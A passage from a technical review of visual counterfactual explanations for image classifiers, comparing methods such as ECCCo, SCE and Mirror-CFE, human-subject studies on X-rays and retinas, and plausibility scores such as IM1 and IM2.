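The first two terms are the classification loss and the distance from the input, and the third is the energy penalty, which raises the target logit itself. The classification loss depends only on the differences between logits. With logits of 6 for "7" and 2 for "9", and all others negligible, the classifier gives "7" a probability of 98%. Logits of 10 and 6 give the same probability and therefore the same classification loss, but the energy penalty is lower for the second pair.

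The last term, the conformal penalty, discourages images whose classification is ambiguous. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose 90% of held-out images receive a probability of at least 0.3 for their correct label. For a new image, the set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with 0.55 for "7" and 0.40 for "9" gets both labels, and Ω penalises the extra one. ECCCo uses a smoothed count of the labels so that the search can follow its gradient.

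A variant, ECCCo+, uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the training images vary, and restricts the search to those directions. This simple linear method shortens the code and influences the image less than a trained decoder does.

### How large the difference in faithfulness was

The table gives the MNIST results for a simple network with 95% accuracy and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 98% accuracy. Lower values are better for both measures.

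| Method | Simple network: unfaithfulness | Simple network: implausibility | LeNet-5: unfaithfulness | LeNet-5: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Pixel search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

On the simple network, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was only 0.005 (2%) lower than REVISE's, while its implausibility was 40% higher. The averages hardly varied between runs, so the small gap in unfaithfulness is probably repeatable. REVISE's unfaithfulness was only 0.001 higher than that of pixel search, although REVISE generated the entire image with a separate decoder. On LeNet-5, REVISE and ECCCo had the same unfaithfulness to three decimal places, and REVISE's was slightly lower than that of pixel search.

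Altmeyer and colleagues take the LeNet-5 result as evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can coincide when a classifier has learned the data well. That may be true, but the measure may be too coarse to distinguish the methods. If the images drawn from the classifier look mostly like noise, every recognisable digit will be about equally far from them. ECCCo also has an advantage because it minimises the same energy that determines those images.

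Implausibility scores can also disagree with how the images look. Altmeyer and colleagues tested a method by Schut and colleagues, which changes a few pixels at a time until the classifier is confident. They describe the 7 it produced in their opening example as resembling an adversarial example, yet the method had the lowest implausibility of any they tested on LeNet-5, 0.289. They note that many of REVISE's digits looked poor and that ECCCo+'s looked much better, although REVISE had a slightly better implausibility score. REVISE's autoencoder reconstructed digits well, and larger search steps gave better results, so the poor images were not due to a weak autoencoder.

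Their results on tabular data support the argument more strongly. On California housing data, they compared a group of ordinary networks with a group trained both to classify the data and to generate it.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Networks trained to generate: unfaithfulness | Networks trained to generate: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
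| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both groups of networks, even though one group had learned much more about the data. This would be expected if the plausibility came from the autoencoder. ECCCo's counterfactuals were much more plausible for the group that had learned more, so they reflected a difference that REVISE's did not. But this comparison used housing data, where each row has far fewer numbers than an image, and the MNIST results don't establish the same effect for images.

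### Training the classifier to give plausible explanations

*Counterfactual Training*, which shares three authors with ECCCo, changes the classifier instead of the explanation. During training, it generates counterfactuals for the current classifier, then lowers the energy of real images of the target class and raises the energy of the counterfactuals. This trains the classifier to score real images as more plausible than its own implausible counterfactuals. The method also uses unfinished counterfactuals that are still very close to the input as adversarial examples, training the classifier to keep giving them the original label.

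It also drops the conformal penalty, on the grounds that ECCCo's faithfulness depended mainly on the energy penalty. The original work had credited both, but in the housing data, removing the conformal penalty raised unfaithfulness for the ordinary networks only from 3.69 to 3.70, so dropping it seems reasonable.

ECCCo's counterfactuals worked better for this training than those from REVISE or pixel search. *Counterfactual Training* explains that a classifier can learn little from examples that depend mostly on another model. The result is indirect evidence that ECCCo's images contain more information about the classifier than the small gap on MNIST suggests.

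The images improved modestly. Their average distance from real digits fell by 6.4%, and the example digits became recognisable. A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real images, got 70% worse, but its standard error was 218 percentage points, so this result is almost uninformative. The training also cannot help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because it produces a new one.

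### An image that nobody can read

A faithful image is of little use if nobody can interpret it. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024), much like Browne and Swift, distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether people can understand them, and calls for changes that are few, meaningful and perceptible. The high implausibility of ECCCo's digits for the simple network may correctly indicate that the network represents a 7 poorly, which is a reason to distrust it. But an unrecognisable tangle of strokes doesn't show someone who wants to repair the network which feature is at fault. In the lipstick example, a search through pixels might return coloured specks around the mouth, and a viewer could not tell whether the classifier responds to the shape or the colour of the lips.

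Kelly and colleagues take the other side for audits. They argue that an auditor wants to understand the classifier's decision and not the disease, so a counterfactual need not be clinically plausible. A highly realistic image could even obscure the evidence that the classifier uses. Their method makes a small local edit that a person can at least locate:

1. Find the image most similar to the healthy one among those that the classifier labels as diseased.
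2. Identify a minimal set of pixels in that image that is enough for the classifier to label it diseased when the rest is blank.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image, at the place where those pixels lie.
4. Move the brightness of each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value found in the set.
5. If the class doesn't flip, repeat with a larger rectangle.

The better of the method's two versions flipped the classifier's prediction for 85% of brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and for 67% of skin images within 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model flipped more of the skin images, but with much larger changes. Kelly and colleagues interpret the small distances as a sign that the method shows the decision boundary more directly. Distance alone doesn't support this, because adversarial examples are also very close to their inputs.

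The method also keeps less of the classifier's evidence than its description suggests, because it sorts the selected pixel values by brightness and discards their arrangement. If the classifier recognises a tumour by its outline, the edit cannot reproduce that outline and has to change the predicted class with a brighter or darker patch. The patch may then misrepresent what the classifier normally uses, even though no generator has hidden anything. Kelly and colleagues leave testing whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

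### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, try to satisfy both sides. They prefer a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the classifier's features to a good one that doesn't, but they also require an explanation that people can understand. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) combines four parts:

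- A diffusion model filters the gradients that the search follows, which suppresses changes that do not resemble real data.
- A second network, trained to copy the classifier, supplies those gradients. Its training includes adversarial examples and blends of two images, so its output varies more smoothly and the search is less likely to exploit a local quirk.
- After each step, SCE restores the original pixels wherever the edit is unnecessary, which keeps the change small enough to understand.
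- When SCE makes another counterfactual for the same image, it blocks the changes it has already used.

The search stops only when the original classifier's decision changes. Blocking the changes made in earlier counterfactuals could expose the lipstick classifier, if the generator can vary lipstick and smile separately. For example, if the first counterfactual changed the lipstick, the second would have to change something else.

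Bender and colleagues tested SCE on classifiers with known faults. In one experiment, they added a copyright-style tag to CelebA portraits so that it correlated with smiling. In another, they used microscope images of tissue in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They compared SCE with three other diffusion methods. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip a separately trained copy of the classifier. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining with the counterfactuals.

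| Method | Tag: flip rate | Tag: non-adversarial rate | Tag: gain | Hospital: flip rate | Hospital: non-adversarial rate | Hospital: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

DiME flipped the class in 93% of the tissue images, but retraining with its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate on these images but the highest gain from retraining. The gain is more useful here than the flip rate because it depends on whether the images helped correct a real fault, not just on whether they changed the prediction.

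The non-adversarial rate favours SCE because SCE's search and the test both use smoothed copies of the classifier. The gain avoids this problem but comes from a simulated user who knows the correct answers. A real person might overlook or misinterpret the same edits.

Removing only the diffusion model reduced the gain from 93.4% to 32.8% on a simple artificial data set of squares against plain backgrounds, which is some evidence that supplying realism with another network helped to reveal the fault. These images vary in only four ways, which a generator can learn almost completely. This is close to the best case for a generator, and the result doesn't show what would happen with a feature that the generator cannot draw.

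SCE can also hide a classifier's faults. Its smoothed copy is designed to ignore local quirks, so an auditor would learn little about a classifier whose main weakness is such a quirk. One of its portraits reduced the predicted smile by covering the face with heavy makeup. The classifier may respond to makeup, but the diffusion model could also have learned to change makeup and expression together. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that SCE relies on auxiliary models.

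### Drawing from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, keep a decoder but use the classifier itself as the encoder. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. For two classes, this layer draws a flat boundary through the space of features. If z is the image's feature vector and the boundary consists of the points where w · z + b = 0, the method moves to

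z_k = z − 2k · (w · z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

At k = 0.5 the new point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the reflection of z on the other side. If an image's log-odds for the target class start at −2, they rise to 0 and then to 2, so the probability of that class rises from 12% to 50% and then to 88%. A decoder turns the points along the way into a sequence of images. The method calculates the route from the classifier's own weights, so no other latent space determines which features should change.

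The decoder still had to learn how to draw those features. When Chowdhury and colleagues penalised the distance between its output and the input, it learned to add invisible adversarial noise. They replaced this penalty with one that makes relative distances between images match those between their features. On larger images, the output was blurry because the classifier had discarded fine detail, so they used skip connections to carry detail from the classifier's earlier layers to the decoder. With unedited skip connections, the portraits closely matched their inputs, but only 3% changed class. Adding a network that edits the detail in regions that matter for the two classes raised this share to 94%.

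The table compares two images from each sequence, the first to change class and the mirror image at k = 1, with images from C3LT and from PGD, a standard adversarial attack. All four kinds of image changed the class almost every time. Each cell gives the FID, then the share of images that kept the target class after blurring, which should remove adversarial noise.

| Method | MNIST digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
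|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.6, 74% | 10.1, 88% | 147.6, 99% |
| C3LT | 9.0, 79% | 11.6, 87% | 96.0, 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, first to flip | 3.3, 99% | 2.8, 99% | 86.0, 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, k = 1 | 3.2, 99% | 4.4, 96% | 132.9, 98% |

Mirror-CFE was clearly better on digits and clothing. The blur test hardly distinguishes the methods on blood cells, where even the deliberate attack passed 99% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe the first counterfactual in their blood-cell example as adversarial, along with two of the three for clothing. Images later in the sequence looked more like the target class but changed more of the original.

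The Mirror-CFE paper measured faithfulness by passing each decoded image back through the classifier and comparing the classifier's confidence with the value intended for that point in the sequence. The average difference was below 3 percentage points on all three data sets. The paper reports this difference only for Mirror-CFE because the other methods don't specify an intended value. But the decoder's training directly rewards this agreement, and the decoder in the Chalmers thesis achieved near-perfect agreement using adversarial patterns.

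Using the classifier as the encoder also leaves the lipstick problem partly unsolved. The classifier's features may change only in the direction of a smile, but the decoder learned to turn those features into images by training on real portraits with an adversarial loss. If most smiling people in those portraits wear lipstick, the decoder may add it even when the classifier doesn't use it.

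## What human viewers notice and conclude

A person comparing a portrait with its counterfactual sees several differences and has to decide which ones the classifier responds to. They might mistake an artefact for evidence and conclude, for example, that the classifier uses the background when the decoder just failed to reproduce it. Blur might keep them from seeing a change that the classifier does respond to. They might also trust an explanation too much because the image looks sharp.

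Some experiments test whether people can tell that an image is generated, and others test whether seeing it helps people understand the classifier. Success on one doesn't imply success on the other. In the lipstick example, a perfectly realistic portrait would still mislead viewers about the classifier. Both kinds of experiment are uncommon. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation.

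### Spotting a generated retina

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested the realism of their diffusion counterfactuals with an odd-one-out task. In each trial, participants saw two real photographs of retinas and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the generated image. All three images belonged to the same class, so a healthy eye edited to show diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) appeared beside two eyes that really had the disease. Chance accuracy was 33%.

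Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images each completed 80 trials. Half the trials used diffusion counterfactuals. The other half used sparse counterfactuals, which come from an older method that follows the gradients of a robust classifier without a generative model.

The participants picked out the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval: 31.7% to 41.1%). Ophthalmologists picked out the sparse counterfactuals 90.4% of the time, and AI researchers did so 80.6% of the time. The sparse method left unnatural lines and visible waves around lesions.

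These rates include lucky guesses. If a participant recognises a share q of the generated images and guesses on the rest, the expected success rate is

p = q + (1 − q)/3

A rate of 36.3% then corresponds to recognising about 4% of the images, and the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 12%. The ophthalmologists' rate of 90.4% on sparse counterfactuals corresponds to recognising 86%.

Participants found it easier to identify counterfactuals that showed a healthy retina than those that showed a diseased one. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model smooths the image where it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them. A viewer comparing such an image with the original might think the classifier responds to the smoothness.

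The results were weaker for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. Ophthalmologists did better than chance at spotting counterfactuals in all four classes. They picked out 66.7% of the counterfactuals of healthy eyes, the rate expected if they recognised half of them and guessed on the rest. The diffusion model filled the cavities left by severe disease with normal-looking tissue but didn't restore the thickness of the layers. Counterfactuals with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, had bumps that looked too regular.

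The wrong thickness may reveal which features the classifier uses. Most of the diseased scans in the data set showed advanced disease, and Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness. If so, correcting the thickness would have made the image more realistic but hidden this weakness.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer. They were right on 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 100 gradings of each kind. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65, so if accuracy on real images is 81%, accuracy on generated images could be about 64% to 88%.

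The generated images in the grading test were also some of the most convincing, because Ilanchezian and colleagues chose only those that more than five participants had taken for real in the odd-one-out task. Before either test, they had also removed images if the classifier misclassified the original or gave the target class a probability of 0.5 or less. But the real images had the advantage of including a few extreme cases of disease, which are the easiest to grade, while the generated ones included none.

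One of the participating ophthalmologists, who took part in both tests, and two of the four AI researchers co-wrote the study. Knowing the method's typical faults would probably have helped them spot its images, so their participation is unlikely to explain the low detection rate. Its effect on the grading is less clear.

The results support the claim that the photographs look real and show recognisable disease. Someone using them as explanations would need to work out what the classifier uses, and neither test asked participants to do that. Participants also didn't see the original eye beside its counterfactual, so they could not tell whether the diffusion model had changed a patient's blood vessels.

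### Finding a bias when the answer is known

To test whether people understand a classifier, researchers need to know which attributes it uses. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created artificial images of two kinds of animal made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks also varied with the class, while the background and the animal's posture did not. The researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier.

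One study recruited 240 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score, and the second saw rows of counterfactuals that changed gradually from one class to the other. The third saw concepts, which are groups of images with highlighted regions that a program had found inside the network. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 192 people remained.

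The counterfactual group answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and the sorted-grid group 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The concept group answered 32.2% correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some differences between attributes were larger than these averages show. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's score change that a straight-line effect of the attribute explains.

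| Attribute | Predictions flipped by changing it | R² | Correct with sorted grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.933 | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (flips and R² for bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 | 70.4% | 71.0% |

The counterfactuals helped people discover the colour bias, which is hard to see in ordinary images because both classes contain blue and red animals. But they also led more people to believe that the background mattered.

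In their written answers, 29 people in the counterfactual group reported no change in the background, and 21 noticed a slight change. Of these, nine thought the change too small to matter and 12 concluded that the background was relevant. 79% of 62 people answered the question about the background correctly, so those 12 account for nearly all of the roughly 13 wrong answers. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the change with a separate network trained to predict the attributes from an image. Along a row of counterfactuals, the background changed by 0.045 on average, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour (0.440).

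This is unusually direct evidence of people mistaking an incidental change for a relevant one, though the error was partly reasonable. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. But block shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction, while the background moved it either way.

The counterfactuals also came from a nearly ideal generator. The classifier was an invertible network, so it generated them itself with no reconstruction error. An autoencoder would add many more incidental changes that viewers could misread, but the experiment doesn't measure how much worse they would do.

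### Predicting what the classifier will say

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, found a much larger benefit from counterfactuals. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and generated counterfactuals with a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that translate images between two classes, one in each direction. They added a penalty for when the classifier doesn't confidently assign the translated image to the target class, which raised the flip rate from 37.8% to 94.7%.

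Each of the 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care, saw either counterfactuals, LIME heat maps or LRP heat maps. LIME and LRP are established methods for marking the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A slider blended the X-ray into the counterfactual or the heat map. Participants predicted the classifier's decision for 12 X-rays, half of which it had classified wrongly, and learned the true answer after each one.

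The counterfactual group predicted the decisions far more accurately than the LRP group (d = 1.47) and the LIME group (d = 1.55). The effect size d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. The counterfactual group also found its explanations more satisfying (d = 0.70 and 0.64) and was more confident in its correct predictions, but not in its incorrect ones.

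However, the counterfactual group had a clue that the others lacked, because a counterfactual nearly always shows the class that the classifier did not choose. If moving the slider makes the lungs clearer, the classifier almost certainly predicted "pneumonia", and if it makes them cloudier, "healthy". The heat maps showed where the classifier had found evidence but not which decision the evidence supported. Participants who saw counterfactuals could therefore do well by noticing the direction of the change, even if they could not predict the classifier's decision on an X-ray without an explanation.

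After the 12 predictions, Mertes and colleagues asked participants to describe what the classifier pays attention to. The counterfactual group gave better answers than the LRP group (d = 0.85) and the LIME group (d = 0.66), and the clue in the prediction task doesn't explain this. However, the researchers scored the answers on the assumption that the classifier relies on cloudiness in the lungs. They based this on the training data, where cloudiness defined the pneumonia class, and did not establish it by experiment.

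The CycleGAN learned from the same two classes, so it would probably have drawn cloudy lungs even for a classifier that relied on something else, such as the metal marker in the earlier X-ray example. Participants would then have received full marks for a wrong description. The low flip rate of the ordinary CycleGAN also suggests that making the lungs look diseased was often not enough to change this classifier's decision. The extra penalty may have produced stronger cloudiness, a faint adversarial pattern or both.

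They also warn that their images exaggerate the relevant features. This probably helped people without medical training, but a radiologist might find the changes overdone.

### Real images that explain less

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether unedited real images make the best counterfactuals, as they should if viewers mainly need realism. Their paper, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used programs that play the video game Space Invaders. These programs choose actions instead of assigning classes, so a counterfactual is an edited game frame that makes the program choose a different action.

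Separate experiments measured realism and usefulness. In the first, on realism, 30 people without machine learning expertise played the game for five minutes, then rated 30 frames from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten frames came from the game, ten from the full generator and ten from a simplified version.

In the second experiment, participants had to decide which of two game-playing programs was flawed. The flawed one could not see the position of its own ship. The two programs scored nearly the same, and people could not identify the flawed one by watching it play. Every participant judged the programs with and without explanations, which were generated frames for one group and real frames for the other. The real frames were chosen from 25 million stored ones by finding the most similar moment at which the program had taken a different action.

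The generated frames helped people identify the flawed program more than the real frames or no explanation did. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the generated frames were not always completely true to the game, so they evidently did not have to be perfectly realistic to help.

The generated frames were closer to the original than the real ones, which is a likely reason for their advantage. They differed from it in only a few places. The nearest real frame, even among 25 million, was sometimes quite unlike the original, and viewers then had to work out which of many differences mattered. Because the two kinds of frame differed in proximity as well as realism, the experiment doesn't show that realism is unimportant.

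Another possible reason is that the generator's settings caused part of the difference participants saw between the two programs. Olson and colleagues raised one weight from the usual 50 to 100 for the flawed program, to make the changes easier to see. They note that a larger weight makes frames respond more strongly to the chosen action, and that an extreme weight makes the frames unrealistic.

### The counterfactuals that people draw

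Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a network on MNIST digits and selected 50 that it had misclassified. For each one, 42 computer science students were told the correct digit and the network's wrong answer, then used a simple drawing tool to change the image so that the network would label it correctly. Five more people did the same with 30 misclassified sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

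The researchers compared these drawings with the output of REVISE and of three methods that adjust pixels directly, including a plain search of the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

People changed the digits significantly more than the three pixel methods did. The half of the students who were told to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than the pixel methods. When the network had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the pixel methods made almost invisible changes. People also added marks more often than they erased them.

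REVISE's edits were the closest in size to those people made, and its digits looked well formed. But the classifier can have low confidence in an image that a person would accept as a clear digit. Delaney and colleagues ran the classifier repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random and averaged its confidence in the correct digit. The average was 0.94 for the human drawings, between 0.59 and 0.66 for the pixel methods and 0.33 for REVISE.

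For these comparisons, the researchers averaged all the participants' drawings of an item into one image. This strengthens the finding about distance, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average. For example, if two people each add one stroke in a different place, the average image contains both strokes at half strength. Its sum of absolute pixel differences from the original equals the average for the two drawings, and its straight-line distance is smaller. The effect on the confidence scores is less clear, since nobody drew the image that the network scored.

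Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to typical examples of the target class. In their experiment, people drew such images when asked to correct a mistake, but no participant used one to work out how the network behaves, so the experiment doesn't show that people learn more from them.

The students also knew what a 5 looks like but had almost no information about the network, so they could make a plausible 5 but had no way to make a faithful one. In the post-office example, no participant would think to draw the printed bar in the corner that the classifier relies on. Human drawings are therefore a reasonable standard for the kind of change people find meaningful, but not for whether a counterfactual describes the classifier.

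### Evidence that disappears before the edit

A viewer cannot notice a feature that the autoencoder has already removed. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, measured how much this affects chest X-rays. Their method encodes the image as z, calculates the gradient of the prediction f once, and decodes a series of points along that direction:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(g(z))/∂z

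Here g is the decoder and λ sets the step size. The decoded images form a short animation in which signs of disease shrink or grow.

For each condition, Cohen and colleagues passed 500 X-rays through the autoencoder without editing them, separately for images with and without the condition. Across three classifiers, the average prediction fell by 0.12 when the condition was present and by 0.04 when it was absent. The autoencoder therefore seems to have removed some of the evidence for disease. The table shows the averages for four conditions, using images with the condition and the classifier that the researchers later tested with radiologists.

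| Condition | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mass | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The classifier's threshold is 0.5, so in the first three conditions the average crosses it before the edit begins. Many individual X-rays probably changed class in the same way.

The accompanying heat map compares the edited images with the reconstruction, so neither the map nor the animation shows the evidence that the autoencoder had already lost.

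A larger code preserved more detail but didn't make the explanations easier to read. The ribs disappeared with a very small code, but with a large one the animation showed scattered spots instead of a heart changing size, even though the heat map overlapped better with the areas experts had marked. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers, partly by judging which animations looked clearest.

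Small objects such as bullets caused a similar problem in Space Invaders. Olson and colleagues changed the loss to ignore errors of up to about two brightness levels out of 255. This made the background count for less and kept the bullets in the images. Without this change, viewers could not have learned from the images that a program responds to bullets.

They also found that people easily overlook small changes, so they highlighted these changes in colour. The highlights show differences between the edited frame and the original, so they can also mark reconstruction errors. None of these experiments measured how often viewers missed a change because of blur.

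### Confidence in wrong predictions

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether their animations help radiologists recognise a classifier's mistakes. Two radiologists, with two and 12 years of experience, viewed 240 X-rays that the classifier had labelled as showing one of six conditions. Half of these predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three ordinary heat maps and once with the animation and its own heat map, and each time rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. At least one of the radiologists appears to have co-written the paper.

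A useful explanation should raise viewers' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. With the animation, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.01), and confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04, a change that was not statistically significant. The gap between the two therefore widened by only 0.11 points. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower scores for wrong predictions and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, although some of the labels may have been wrong.

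*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the results of the same experiment by condition. The animation seemed to help most with masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. In some X-rays, the classifier had mistaken a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The animation showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious.

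The port is a good example of how a counterfactual can expose an error, but the figures for masses are weak evidence of a general benefit because each comes from only 40 pairs of ratings. If the ratings for masses varied about as much as those for all conditions together, the standard error is roughly 0.16, so a fall of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

Both readers preferred the animations to the ordinary heat maps, and one said that they increased confidence that the model was using the right feature for most conditions. The other suspected that the classifier sometimes detected a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it. A viewer without the medical knowledge to notice the tube might have accepted the same animation as evidence of disease.

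Other experiments suggest that people's trust in a system does not always match how well they understand it. In the pneumonia study, people who saw LIME heat maps trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, though they were much worse at predicting its decisions. In pilot tests for the experiment with artificial animals, participants considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a simulated app that gave insulin advice. Explanations did not help people predict the right advice, and people followed the app even when it was wrong.

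None of these experiments varied image quality while keeping the edit the same, so they cannot show whether a sharp image by itself makes people trust an explanation more. Olson and colleagues had two generators of different quality, but they used the simplified one only in the experiment on realism.

A direct test could show participants an original image and its counterfactual at several levels of sharpness, with both blurred equally. The classifier would still receive the unblurred images, so its scores would stay the same. Participants would rate their trust and then predict the classifier's decisions on new images shown without explanations. If sharper images raised trust without improving predictions, the added trust would come from image quality rather than from a better understanding of the classifier.

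## Scores that compare counterfactual methods

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most papers compare methods with automatic scores calculated over a whole test set. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such scores for explanations of all kinds, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. They report that an earlier review by Bayrak and Bach lists 66 scores for counterfactuals alone.

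Scores for plausibility or realism depend on another model, usually an autoencoder or a second classifier, so a poor counterfactual can score well because of that model's faults.

### A test of the scores themselves

Hvilshøj and colleagues applied the common scores to counterfactuals whose quality people can judge by eye. They used three methods:

- **Pixel search** minimises the objective of Wachter and colleagues, with the sum of absolute pixel differences as the distance. Its edits are tiny and nearly adversarial.
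- **Prototype search**, by Van Looveren and Klaise, also changes pixels directly, but uses an autoencoder to pull the image's code towards a typical code of the target class. Hvilshøj and colleagues expected better images from it, but most looked no better than those from pixel search.
- **ECINN**, the invertible network mentioned earlier, redraws the image. Its results are the most realistic and differ most from the input.

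An important flaw in the comparison is that ECINN explains its own invertible network, while the other two methods explain an ordinary convolutional classifier. A better score for ECINN could therefore come from a better search or from a classifier that is harder to fool. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to study the scores, not find the best method.

The comparison used three sets of images. In FakeMNIST, an artificial version of MNIST, each digit has a random label, shown by a mark in a ten-pixel strip in the top left corner. The digit itself is irrelevant, so a good counterfactual changes only the strip. The other two sets were MNIST and CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits in which the methods added or removed makeup. All scores except the flip rate cover only edits that changed the predicted class. On FakeMNIST, this excludes 32% of pixel search's attempts and none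 of ECINN's.

### IM1 and IM2

Van Looveren and Klaise also introduced two plausibility scores, IM1 and IM2, based on autoencoders trained on a single class. If c is a counterfactual that should move from class p to class q, then

IM1(c) = ‖c − AE_q(c)‖² / (‖c − AE_p(c)‖² + ε)

AE_q is an autoencoder trained only on images of the target class, AE_p is one trained only on images of the original class, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a method edits a 9 into a 7. If the autoencoder for 7s rebuilds the edited image with a squared error of 2 and the one for 9s rebuilds it with an error of 4, IM1 is 0.5. Lower values are better, and a value below 1 means the image fits the target class better than the original class.

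IM2 compares two reconstructions with each other:

IM2(c) = ‖AE_q(c) − AE(c)‖² / (‖c‖₁ + ε)

AE is an autoencoder trained on all classes, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. A low score means the two autoencoders return similar images, which should happen when c fits both the target class and the data as a whole.

Each cell in the table gives IM1 and then IM2 multiplied by 100. For MNIST, Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals on two brightness scales and trained new autoencoders for each scale.

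| Images | Pixel search | Prototype search | ECINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | 1.22, 0.49 | 1.03, 1.23 | 0.68, 0.21 |
| MNIST, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.88, 0.17 |
| MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 1.06, 2.46 | 1.04, 1.94 | 0.89, 1.47 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.98, 0.47 | 0.99, 0.52 | 1.03, 0.53 |

On the digits, both scores were best for ECINN, which matches what people see. On the portraits, IM1 was almost the same for all the methods, and by its small differences the methods ranked in the wrong order, with the nearly adversarial edits first. This is probably because an autoencoder trained on faces with makeup can also rebuild a face without it. If hair and background add 100 to the error of both autoencoders, and the makeup adds 1 to one error and 3 to the other, IM1 is 101/103, or 0.98, although the makeup alone would give 1/3, or 0.33.

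IM1 also depends on the target class. When Hvilshøj and colleagues compared a 1 edited into a 7 with a 1 edited into a 0, the two looked about equally realistic, but the 7 had half the IM1 of the 0. They suggest that an image with more white pixels produces a larger reconstruction error. A method can therefore get a better average just because its target classes are easier to reconstruct.

Removing information from an image can improve its IM2 score. In one example, an almost completely black image scored better than a recognisable 8. Any autoencoder can reproduce black, so the two reconstructions agree and the numerator of IM2 is close to zero.

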